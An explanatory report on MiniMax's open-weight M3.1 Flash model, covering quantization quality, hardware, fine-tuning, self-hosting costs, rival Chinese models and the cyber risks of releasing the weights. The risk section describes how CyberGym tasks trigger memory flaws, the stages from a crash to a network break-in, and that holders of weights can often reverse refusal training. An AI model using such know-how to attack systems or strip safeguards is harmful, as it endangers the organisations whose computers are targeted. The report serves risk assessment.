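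*MiniMax-M3-AWQ on 4× GB10*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, describes a user's test of a 4-bit copy of M3, run with a draft model on a cluster of four of Nvidia's small GB10 machines. The cluster wrote 32 tokens per second with an empty context and 25.5 with 64,000 tokens already in it. Reading long prompts was the bigger problem. The cluster read about 1,600 tokens per second, so a 64,000-token prompt took around 40 seconds, and a million tokens would take over ten minutes even if it didn't slow down. The user also had to patch vLLM in several places to get these results.

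### What top-1 agreement measures

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions in a text where the compressed copy and the original model rank the same token first. Across seven kinds of text, the average is about 89.9% for Unsloth's 1-bit file, 91.5% for the 2-bit file and 98.0% for the 4-bit file.

The 91.5% figure is how often the compressed copy and the original rank the same token first, and it doesn't mean the copy is 91.5% as good. Suppose the original gives "finished" a 40% chance and "completed" 38% after the words "The backup has". If compression swaps those numbers, the test counts a disagreement, although either word would do. Now suppose the original gives "not" a 95% chance in the sentence "Do not delete this folder", and the copy gives it 55%. The test counts an agreement because "not" is still first. But the recommended settings have the model choose at random among likely tokens,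 in proportion to their probabilities, so the copy would leave out "not" much more often.

The score also depends on the type of text. The 1-bit file agrees with the original on 94.9% of tokens in math but only 86.2% in chat. Once a calculation is under way, the next symbol often has only one sensible value, whereas a chat reply can continue in many ways. The higher score in math therefore doesn't show that compression does less harm there. One wrong digit can also spoil an answer whose other tokens all match.

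Even the lossless file reaches only 97.8% in chat, probably because different software does the arithmetic in slightly different ways, which can reverse a near tie. If 97.8% is the practical maximum, the 4-bit file's 97.3% is only half a point below it, while the 2-bit file is more than nine points below.

These scores are still useful for comparing files. Unsloth's 194 GB file agrees with the original more often than a generic 4-bit file of about 230 GB in all seven categories, which include coding and agent work. But none of the categories covers long-context retrieval, where a small error can make sparse attention skip a block. A good test is to run a few dozen of your own tasks on both the file and the paid service. With 256 GB of memory, the 4-bit file is the obvious one to try first.

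### Chinese chips

MiniMax named eight Chinese chip makers as partners for the open release: Huawei (Ascend chips), T-Head, Kunlunxin, Moore Threads, Biren, Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX. 凤凰网 reported that the model was already connected to all of them on the first day, while 杨 reported that MiniMax and the chip makers were jointly "advancing" first-day access. Both reported that vLLM, SGLang and FlagOS (a project of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence) would help adapt the model to different chips.

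| Chips | Evidence that M3.1 Flash runs on them |
|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell, AMD MI350 series | Public launch commands and speed results |
| Nvidia Rubin | Dedicated software and speed results |
| Huawei Ascend | Announced; public instructions for M3 |
| The other seven Chinese makers' chips | Announced |

Neither report gives a speed or an accuracy score for any of the Chinese chips. The Ascend claim is the most believable of the eight because M3 already works on Ascend chips. vLLM's Ascend documentation explains how to run M3 on several generations of Huawei hardware, including with image input and tool calling.

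Those instructions use 16-bit and 8-bit versions of M3, but M3.1 Flash comes in a 4-bit format designed by Nvidia. A chip that doesn't support that format would need either software to unpack the numbers as the model runs or a converted copy of the weights. At 8 bits per parameter, the copy would take up about 430 GB, losing much of the new model's size advantage. Before buying Chinese hardware for M3.1 Flash, a company should ask the maker for the converted model's benchmark scores as well as its speed, since a conversion that runs quickly may still give worse answers.

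### Training it further

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on new data, such as a company's past support tickets. Fine-tuning all of M3.1 Flash's parameters takes far more memory than running the model. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights, the planned changes to them and the records used to calculate those changes. For 428 billion parameters, that is 6.8 TB, or the memory of 24 B300s, not counting the training text.

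Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to some of them:

$$W' = W + BA$$

*W* is one of the model's tables of weights. If it has 6,000 rows and 6,000 columns, it contains 36 million numbers. *B* could then have 6,000 rows and 16 columns, and *A* could have 16 rows and 6,000 columns. Their product is the same size as *W*, but training adjusts only the 192,000 numbers in *B* and *A*, about 0.5% as many as in *W*. The original weights can stay in 4 bits, and the company can store *B* and *A* in a small separate file.

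vLLM says it supports reinforcement learning with LoRA directly on the 4-bit weights of M3.1 Flash, using the open-source training library veRL. vLLM generates the model's attempts at each task, and veRL adjusts only the LoRA numbers, which vLLM then loads for the next round. Using the same 4-bit weights for the attempts and the training should help keep the training stable.

vLLM's summary describes support for the process but gives no example of a model that improved through it. NVIDIA says developers can also fine-tune M3 with its NeMo software. In either case, the hardest part for most companies will be finding good examples or writing a reliable scoring program. If the model only lacks facts about the business, a search tool is a better choice, since the company can update it without training anything.

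### When is it worth it?

SemiAnalysis estimates the rental price of a B300 at $2.26 to $3.00 an hour, so renting four costs $217 to $288 a day whether or not anyone uses them. The table compares MiniMax's prices for M3.1 Flash with the cost of running M3 on rented B300s that are busy all day. Costs are per million tokens, with input and output combined.

| Work | Speed per user on the rented chips | MiniMax's service | Rented chips |
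|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, nothing cached | 50 tokens per second | $0.20 | $0.06–0.07 |
| Chat, nothing cached | 150 tokens per second | $0.20 | $0.12–0.16 |
| Coding agents, 98% of input cached | 152 tokens per second | $0.023 | $0.015–0.020 |

Renting looks cheaper in every row, but few companies can keep their chips busy day and night. For coding agents, rented chips break even only when they are in use 64% to 84% of the time. On four B300s, that means about 900 to 1,200 jobs a day, each with ten million tokens of input. A team of 20 programmers who each run ten such jobs a day would pay MiniMax about $47, less than a quarter of the lowest daily rent. The comparison also leaves out the cost of the engineers who keep the server running.

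Self-hosting makes more sense for large volumes of uncached text, especially if slow answers are acceptable. At 50 tokens per second per user, rented chips break even when they are busy about 28% to 37% of the time. M3.1 Flash might break even at lower utilization because it needs less memory than M3, but a company would need to measure this on its own workload first.

A workstation is very unlikely to pay for itself. Running nonstop at 30 tokens per second, it would produce about 2.6 million tokens a day, and MiniMax charges $1.56 for that much output. Even counting the price of input, it would take many years to recover the cost of the hardware.

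There are better reasons than price to run the model privately. A hospital or law firm may be unable to send its files to an outside company. A laboratory may need to use the same version for years so that its results stay comparable, and a paid service can change or withdraw a model. Some people also want to train the model themselves or use it without an internet connection. Those who only want to avoid sending data to MiniMax may be able to use another host instead of buying hardware.

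## How does it compare with rival Chinese open models?

The closest rival to M3.1 Flash is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the two are nearly equal. DeepSeek's model is slightly ahead in programming and on Artificial Analysis's overall index, while M3.1 Flash is ahead on business workflows in the comparison MiniMax published. MiniMax's M4 has since scored much higher than M3.1 Flash, but people can't download it yet.

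### The rivals

Five other Chinese developers have recent models that people can download, or very probably can.

| Model | Developer | In use by | Can people download the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | September 2026, updated in October | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Z.ai, also known as Zhipu | November 2026 | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 | Moonshot AI | December 2026 | Probably |
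| Qwen 3.8 27B | Alibaba | August 2026 | Probably |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi | June 2026 | Yes |

DeepSeek put the weights of its October update on Hugging Face, with code and instructions for running them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026). Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3 Flash under the same MIT licence. In November, Artificial Analysis added the model to an index of how accurately different hosts run open models.

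The evidence that Kimi K3.1 is an open-weight model is indirect. In its M4 announcement, MiniMax cites K3.1 speed results that SemiAnalysis measured on Nvidia's GB300 chip. An outside firm normally needs the weights to run such a test. Moonshot also published the weights of the earlier Kimi K2.6, which Artificial Analysis listed in June as an open-weight model alongside MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Alibaba keeps some of its Qwen models closed but has published the weights of many of the small ones.

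These models vary widely in size. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of Z.ai's current series, has 753 billion parameters, while Qwen 3.8 27B has 27 billion, about a sixteenth as many as M3.1 Flash. At 4.5 bits per parameter, the Qwen model would take up about 15 GB and fit on one good graphics card. For someone without a large workstation, it is probably the better one to try first.

### How DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is built

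DeepSeek (2026) launched V4.1 Flash on 10 September as the smallest model in a new family. It started phasing out V4 Pro, which has about 1.7 trillion parameters, and sending V4 Pro customers' requests to V4.1 Flash.

| | M3.1 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 428 billion | 552 billion, plus 196 billion of lookup memory |
| Active parameters, reading the prompt | 23 billion | 8 billion |
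| Active parameters, writing the answer | 23 billion | 16 billion |
| Context window | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Input | Text, images, video | Text, images |

DeepSeek's model uses half as many parameters to read a token as to write one, which is its most unusual feature. According to vLLM, it has a 20-layer encoder followed by a 20-layer decoder. Prompt tokens probably need only the encoder, while each token of the answer goes through both.

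This suits agents, which read far more than they write. Take the job used earlier to compare prices, which has 190,000 tokens of new input and 100,000 tokens of output, with the rest of the input cached. Leaving out attention, a model does about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token:

$$\text{M3.1 Flash:}\quad 2\times 23\times10^{9}\times 290{,}000\approx 1.3\times10^{16}$$

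$$\text{DeepSeek:}\quad 2\times(8\times10^{9}\times 190{,}000+16\times10^{9}\times 100{,}000)\approx 0.6\times10^{16}$$

DeepSeek's model does less than half as much arithmetic for the same text.

The two designs are otherwise similar. DeepSeek's technical report describes sparse attention, a 4-bit KV cache and a DSpark draft model, all of which M3.1 Flash also uses. DeepSeek shrinks the cache further, partly by reusing keys and values across layers. It says the new cache needs a quarter of the fast memory and an eighth of the disk space that the previous generation's did. The smaller cache probably helps DeepSeek charge so much less than MiniMax for cached input.

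M3.1 Flash is smaller than DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which is an advantage for people who run their own copy. V4.1 Flash has 748 billion parameters, including those in Engram, a lookup memory from which the model retrieves parameters by matching short runs of tokens. An earlier DeepSeek Flash model with 304 billion parameters took up 167 GB on Hugging Face (Willison, 2026). If V4.1 Flash stores its parameters equally compactly, it takes up about 410 GB, compared with 250 GB for M3.1 Flash. A workstation with 256 GB of memory can hold the 4-bit copy of M3.1 Flash, but V4.1 Flash would need much heavier compression to fit.

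### Scores on the same tests

| Measure | M3.1 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (programming) | 73.7% | 77.0% | The developers |
| Automation-Bench v1.0.6 (business workflows) | 62.2 | Lower | MiniMax |
| Intelligence Index, October | 43 | 45 | Artificial Analysis |
| Cost per index task, October | $0.22 | $0.26 at peak prices | Artificial Analysis |

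DeepSeek's 3.3-point lead on DeepSWE is within the benchmark's usual margin of error, so it could be due to chance. The companies may also have used different agent software. DeepSeek (2026) ran its tests with mini-swe-v2, a simple program for running coding agents, but MiniMax hasn't published its setup.

雷峰网 reported that M3.1 Flash came first on Automation-Bench, ahead of DeepSeek, in MiniMax's own comparison. DeepSeek had updated its model two days before MiniMax's launch, so MiniMax may have tested the earlier September version.

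The index scores are better evidence because one outside firm tested both models. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* gives DeepSeek's October update a score of 45, two points more than M3.1 Flash scored that month. Only one large open-weight model scored higher. The cost comparison depends on the time of day, and Artificial Analysis used DeepSeek's peak prices. At off-peak prices, which are half as high, an average task would cost about $0.13, or about 40% less than with M3.1 Flash.

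DeepSeek advertised its October update as giving shorter answers than the September version. The update still generated 210 million tokens to complete the index, 50% more than the median for comparable models. Long reasoning is thus a weakness of both Flash models, though Artificial Analysis measured DeepSeek's at 230 tokens per second, compared with the median of just over 170 that MiniMax reports for its own service.

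DeepSeek also did well in Agent Arena, which ranks models by their performance in people's real agent sessions. DoNews' *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜首* (2026), an automatically generated news item, reported that the October update ranked first among open models and eleventh overall on 20 October, based on 7,498 sessions. Its median cost was about $0.18 per task. M3.1 Flash had launched only the evening before and its weights weren't out yet, so this ranking can't show which of the two is better.

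MiniMax and DeepSeek both compared their models with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 and claimed to beat them on some tests. In September, Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reported that early outside evidence supported DeepSeek's claim to offer good value for money more strongly than it supported a lead in intelligence. The outside results for M3.1 Flash also support its value for money more strongly than a lead in intelligence.

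### One campus, built twice

雷峰网 also gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash the 3D campus job that M3.1 Flash completed, and ran both models on the same local setup.

| | M3.1 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | MiniMax Code | OpenCode |
| Time | 55.4 minutes | About 121 minutes |
| Cost | 6.50 yuan | 6.52 yuan at peak prices |
| Met the main requirements | Yes | Yes |
| Buildings correctly labelled in the exported file | All six | All six |

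DeepSeek's web page resembled a data browser, with a list of buildings on the left, details on the right and a slider for the time of day along the bottom. M3.1 Flash's page displayed building numbers and camera views more prominently, and clicking a building gave it an orange outline and a floating label. 雷峰网 preferred M3.1 Flash's page because it made the link between the scene and the data easier to see. Both models left editable source files.

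The trial shows that either model can finish a job like this for a few yuan. It is much weaker evidence that M3.1 Flash is twice as fast, because each model had only one attempt. An agent that makes an early mistake can spend half an hour fixing it, and the same model might avoid that mistake on another attempt.

The choice of software may also have favored MiniMax. MiniMax Code is MiniMax's own program, whereas DeepSeek recommends DeepSeek Harness for the best results with the October update. OpenCode is one of DeepSeek's official partners, so it wasn't an unreasonable choice, but a different program can change how many steps an agent takes and how long it waits for each tool.

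At DeepSeek's peak prices, the earlier example job costs $0.24 on either model. The two models' bills in the campus trial were nearly equal, so if they had a similar mix of cached input, new input and output, they also used a similar number of tokens. In that case, the extra hour may have come from a busy service or slow tools, since DeepSeek's model can write at least as fast as MiniMax's. DeepSeek's model may instead have written much more but reused more of its input, which would also produce an equal bill.

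Someone could separate the models' speed from the software's by running each model ten times in OpenCode, which had already offered the Space Bunny preview, and comparing the typical times.

### Where M3.1 Flash ranks now

Artificial Analysis's index gives a rough history of the competition in 2026, though only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Period | Scores |
|---|---|
| June | MiniMax M3: 55; Kimi K2.6: 54; MiMo-V2.5-Pro: 54 |
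| August | GLM-5.2: 53; DeepSeek V4 Pro: 53; Qwen 3.8 27B: 52 |
| October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 45; M3.1 Flash: 43; M3: 29 |
| November and December | M4: 47; M3.1 Flash: 29; M3: 19 |

M3 was narrowly ahead of the other open models in June. By mid-August, Willison noted, Artificial Analysis ranked a smaller DeepSeek model above it, with 304 billion parameters to M3's 428 billion. M3.1 Flash brought MiniMax back to within two points of DeepSeek. One user quoted by 雷峰网 wrote that MiniMax had at least caught up after falling behind for so long.

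In the August row, Qwen 3.8 27B scored within a point of two models 28 and 63 times as large. M3.1 Flash's 428 billion parameters therefore don't by themselves guarantee better answers, though benchmarks can hide differences and a small model has less room for obscure facts.

M4 outperforms M3.1 Flash but costs $1.74 per task, more than three times as much. Kimi K3.1 probably performs at about the same level as M4. 中财网's *MiniMax M4引爆国产模型拐点 开源多模态加速商业化* (2026) reported that M4 had caught up with K3.1, which it called the leading Chinese model. It cited scores of 33 on the programming test FrontierCode-AA 2.0 and 63.7 on a finance index from the testing firm Vals. The article relies on brokers' research notes, which were promoting M4's commercial prospects.

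DeepSeek's Flash model would score about 30 on the newer version of the index if its score fell in the same proportion as M3.1 Flash's. This is only a rough guess, because the newer version has a different mix of tests, but it suggests that the two Flash models perform at a similar level, well below the largest Chinese models.

### Is it first among Chinese models at operating a computer?

MiniMax claims first place among Chinese models on OSWorld V2 and Agents' Last Exam, but nobody outside the company appears to have published a ranking that confirms or contradicts this.

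The claim is plausible because MiniMax aimed the model at this kind of work, and the model's large gain over M3 in independent tests shows progress on agent tasks. But neither of the October results that put DeepSeek ahead, the index and Agent Arena, used these two benchmarks. A model can rank first at operating a computer through its screen and still be second at other agent tasks.

The claim also depends on which rivals MiniMax included. Developers don't all report scores on the same benchmarks, so a ranking can leave out models that haven't been tested on the benchmark it uses. Test conditions can also change the scores, so a convincing check would run M3.1 Flash, the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the current Kimi model under the same conditions.

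The lead was probably brief. In December, MiniMax said M4 was at the frontier of Chinese models on most of the tasks the company had examined, including computer use.

### Do scarce chips explain the small active parameter counts?

People often argue that Chinese developers use few active parameters because they can't get enough AI chips. The computation needed to train or run a model grows with its active parameters, while its total parameters affect how much information it can store. A company with few chips can therefore get a more capable model from the same amount of computation by keeping the active count low and raising the total.

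The behavior of both MiniMax and DeepSeek fits this explanation. MiniMax says that "persistent compute constraints" make very large models harder to train, and that it ran into power limits on several kinds of chips during most stages of M4's development. Investors had the same concern when M4 came out, according to Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026). DeepSeek charges double at busy times, which its Chinese launch post says is meant to allocate resources more sensibly. The post also invites organizations with about 2,000 graphics processors and a storage cluster to get in touch about running the model at scale. A company with plenty of spare chips would have less need to do either.

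But MiniMax's own models don't show a steady move towards small active counts.

| Model | Active parameters | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| M1, June 2025 | 46 billion | 10% |
| M2, October 2025 | 10 billion | 4% |
| M3 and M3.1 Flash, 2026 | 23 billion | 5% |
| M4, December 2026 | 66 billion | 2% |

The number of active parameters has risen more than sixfold since M2, during a shortage that MiniMax calls persistent. The share of parameters that are active has fallen since M1, which fits the argument better. Scarcity may lead developers to make models sparser without stopping them from making bigger ones.

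MiniMax is especially short of fast memory, and a mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce how much of it a model needs. If memory were the only constraint, a small model like Qwen 3.8 27B would make more sense than one with 2.74 trillion parameters. MiniMax instead eased the shortage by moving most of M4's KV cache to solid-state drives.

Sparse models also make sense for developers with plenty of chips, because fewer active parameters make a model cheaper and faster to run. Nvidia, which makes the chips other developers are short of, builds its Nemotron agent models as mixtures of experts. A good comparison with the leading American models would need their active parameter counts, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish.

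MiniMax says that M4 on Huawei's 950DT chip has three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300 at 100 tokens per second for each user, although the Huawei chip has half the memory and 13% of the computing power. MiniMax supplied the M4 figure and took the Kimi figure from SemiAnalysis, so the two tests may have used different settings. If the gap is even roughly right, good design can make up for a lot of missing hardware. The comparison also counts against the simple argument that hardware scarcity makes labs build efficient models. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, faces the same shortage and seems to have built a model that needs far more computing to run.

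## What risks come with publishing these weights?

The most serious known risk is that M3.1 Flash will help people break into computer systems. MiniMax advertises the model's skill at security work, and now that the weights are public, the company can't see who uses the model for attacks or stop them. The release probably added little to what attackers could already do with other open models, but nobody has published tests that measure this.

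### What 82% on CyberGym means

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 flaws that Google's automatic testing service, OSS-Fuzz, found in 188 widely used programs. Developers have since fixed all of them. For each flaw, an agent gets the program's code from before the fix and a short description of the problem, and has to create an input that triggers the flaw.

As an invented example, suppose a video player reserves memory for a picture based on the width stated in the file, but never checks that the width is right. The agent has to produce a video file that makes the player write past the end of that memory. It can test and revise each attempt, so M3.1 Flash's habit of guessing hinders it less here than on factual questions.

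The grader opens the finished file in the old version of the player and in the fixed one. Both versions contain extra checks that stop the program when it misuses memory. The agent gets credit only if the old version stops and the fixed one keeps running. If both stop, the agent has triggered some other flaw.

A score of 82% on the full set means reproducing about 1,236 flaws. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. At that rate, one person would need about three years to do the same work.

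In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.9% on CyberGym without extended reasoning, and GPT-5 scored 22.0% with it. Current scores are harder to compare. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* reports that its defensive system beats Mythos, Gemini and GPT, but MDASH combines several models. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) ran the open models in its comparison with the same agent software but took the closed models' scores from their developers. A difference of a few points between companies' models may therefore come from the agent software.

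MiniMax says its CyberGym score shows leading ability in "vulnerability discovery and validation". CyberGym's main setting mostly tests validation, because it gives the agent a description of the vulnerability. Another setting leaves the description out, and MiniMax didn't specify in its launch post which setting it used.

The model's training data may also have included some of the answers, because the flaws date from 2017 to April 2025 and the fixes are in public code. Wang and colleagues compared older flaws with newer ones and found no strong sign that memorization had raised scores, but they tested earlier models. 熵野 reported that some users suspect M3.1 Flash of memorizing other test questions.

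### From a crash to a break-in

A CyberGym task ends when the program crashes. An attacker still has to find a computer that runs the faulty version, turn the crash into control of that computer, move to others on the network, and avoid notice. CyberGym is also limited mainly to memory errors in C and C++ programs. It doesn't cover stolen passwords or badly configured servers, which can let an attacker in without any such error.

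MiniMax says its security experts found the model strong at penetration testing, malware analysis and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). These trials measured how useful the model is for security work, and MiniMax gives no figures for them. The launch post reports no safety testing. MiniMax has promised internal and third-party safety evaluations of M4 before it releases that model's weights.

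No outside safety evaluation of M3.1 Flash or M3 appears to be public either. The closest evidence comes from government tests of other Chinese open models. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, in two ways:

- **ExploitBench** uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from reproducing a crash to running code of its own choice on the target.
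- **The Last Ones** is a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, starts from inside the network, and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Model | ExploitBench | Average step reached in The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 11 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 17 of 32 |
| Leading American models | 76.2% | 28.5 of 32 |

The step counts come from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and the ExploitBench averages come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The testers turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models.

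Kimi K3 didn't reach the last stage of ExploitBench on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models reached it on 20. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a crash, which is one of the early stages of ExploitBench. M3.1 Flash could therefore score 82% on CyberGym and still fail at the last stage, which gives an attacker control.

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. Even that success rate is a concern, because an attacker can cheaply try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. With the mix of tokens used earlier to compare prices, the same number of tokens would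 cost about $2.40 on M3.1 Flash.

Retrying is riskier on a real network than in The Last Ones, which has no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers also built in a path to the goal. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone has given it a way in. That might include a neglected office server, but not a bank with a security team.

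### What the developer can no longer do

If someone uses M3.1 Flash through MiniMax's own service to search for a way into a hospital's network, MiniMax could notice the requests, close the account and change its filters so that the next person gets less help. But MiniMax never sees requests made to a downloaded copy. The licence forbids generating illegal content, but someone attacking a hospital is unlikely to obey it.

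Cloud companies that host the model can still monitor their customers. But each company sets its own rules, and an attacker can avoid all of them by running the model on private hardware.

MiniMax also can't withdraw the model. If it deleted the files from its Hugging Face page, people would still have their copies, and Unsloth distributes converted versions for personal computers. If MiniMax develops a new safeguard next year, the owners of these copies will have to choose to install it.

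The remaining protection is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. AISI says that people who have the weights can often easily reverse it. Being able to train a model further is one of the main attractions of open weights, and that training can also remove refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few tasks in AISI's tests, but the testers still completed their evaluation.

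Keeping weights private helps only if the developer uses the control this gives it. UK AISI and CAISI first published their results on Kimi K3 before Moonshot was due to release its weights, and even then the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop attacks. If MiniMax's service is equally permissive, publishing the weights removed less protection than it would have for a closely monitored model.

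### Could attackers already do this?

Judging the release requires knowing its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could do without it. By October 2026, attackers could already download strong models. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short security tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer attacks, it was almost seven months behind the best closed models. DeepSeek's models were also cheap, so the low price of M3.1 Flash gave attackers little new.

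The hardware requirements may matter more. M3.1 Flash is much smaller than GLM-5.2 and can run on a big workstation, so an attacker could use it at home, though slowly, without leaving a record with a cloud company. This would help the attacker if M3.1 Flash is better at hacking than other models of its size. Its CyberGym score doesn't settle whether it is, and nobody has published its results on ExploitBench or The Last Ones.

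The marginal-risk argument is also weaker when developers use it one after another. Each may be right that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one released, even though the total change over a year is large. The record for 2026 fits this pattern. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newer model, whose weights came out in November, matches an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures. It is the first open model to reach that level, though neither model completed the hardest network. AISI thinks the gap between open and closed models has broadly held, but open models can now do much more than they could in July.

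MiniMax probably could not have kept such abilities out of circulation by holding back M3.1 Flash, because within weeks people could also download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is probably stronger. M3.1 Flash is far behind M4 on the newest version of Artificial Analysis's index, and Kimi K3.1 probably performs at about M4's level.

Moonshot had at least tried to reduce the danger. The day after MiniMax published its weights, Moonshot said it had curbed its own new model's offensive abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had cut hacking data before the release. AISI's later result suggests that the model kept a great deal of this ability. It might have been even stronger without the cuts, but much of what an attacker needs is ordinary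 skill at reading code and using a computer, which a developer can't remove without ruining a coding model.

### What defenders and researchers gain

The same abilities help people who protect software. Wang and colleagues used agents to test current programs and found 34 previously unknown flaws. They reported all of them to the maintainers, who had fixed ten by the time the paper came out. A volunteer who maintains a small program could do similar work with M3.1 Flash for a few dollars. A company could check private code on its own machines without sending it to anyone.

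Finding a flaw protects people only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a follow-up benchmark, therefore also tests whether agents can write the fix, but it warns that the same skills could make attacks easier. One setting in the original CyberGym gives the agent the published fix along with the faulty code, as an attacker would have when targeting computers that haven't installed the update. A browser that updates itself overnight is exposed only briefly, but a hospital scanner may go months without an update. Better models give attackers more chances during that time, even if they also help the manufacturer write the fix sooner.

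Most defenders don't need open weights to search code for flaws, because Microsoft's system and MiniMax's paid service can both do it. A service can also block a customer who misuses it. Publishing the weights mainly helps people who need a private or modified copy.

Publishing the weights also helps independent researchers. AISI says that some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to a model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can now test M3.1 Flash without MiniMax's permission, so outsiders could carry out the missing safety evaluation, though the results would come too late to affect the decision to publish.

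The strongest argument against the way MiniMax handled the release is that a developer can estimate the risk before publishing. It can train a private copy to be as good at hacking as possible, then compare it with models people can already download, to get a rough idea of what a determined attacker could make from the weights. If the copy is only slightly more capable than those models, the developer can publish with better evidence and the benefits arrive a few weeks late, but if it is much more capable, the developer can still change its plans.

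### Anthropic's choice in April

By contrast, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations in April 2026, citing a leap in hacking ability, so that they could secure their software first. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

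Mythos Preview was far more capable than the Chinese models that governments tested that summer. A later version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with one for Kimi K3. AISI found that it also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. M3.1 Flash hasn't been tested on either network, so its release is not evidence that MiniMax accepted the same danger Anthropic had refused. Its CyberGym score isn't evidence that the danger was small, either.

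Anthropic could also loosen its restrictions gradually. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, June 2026) announced a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Such safeguards work only while the developer controls the service. The restriction gave defenders only about seven months, the time between Anthropic's decision and the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.
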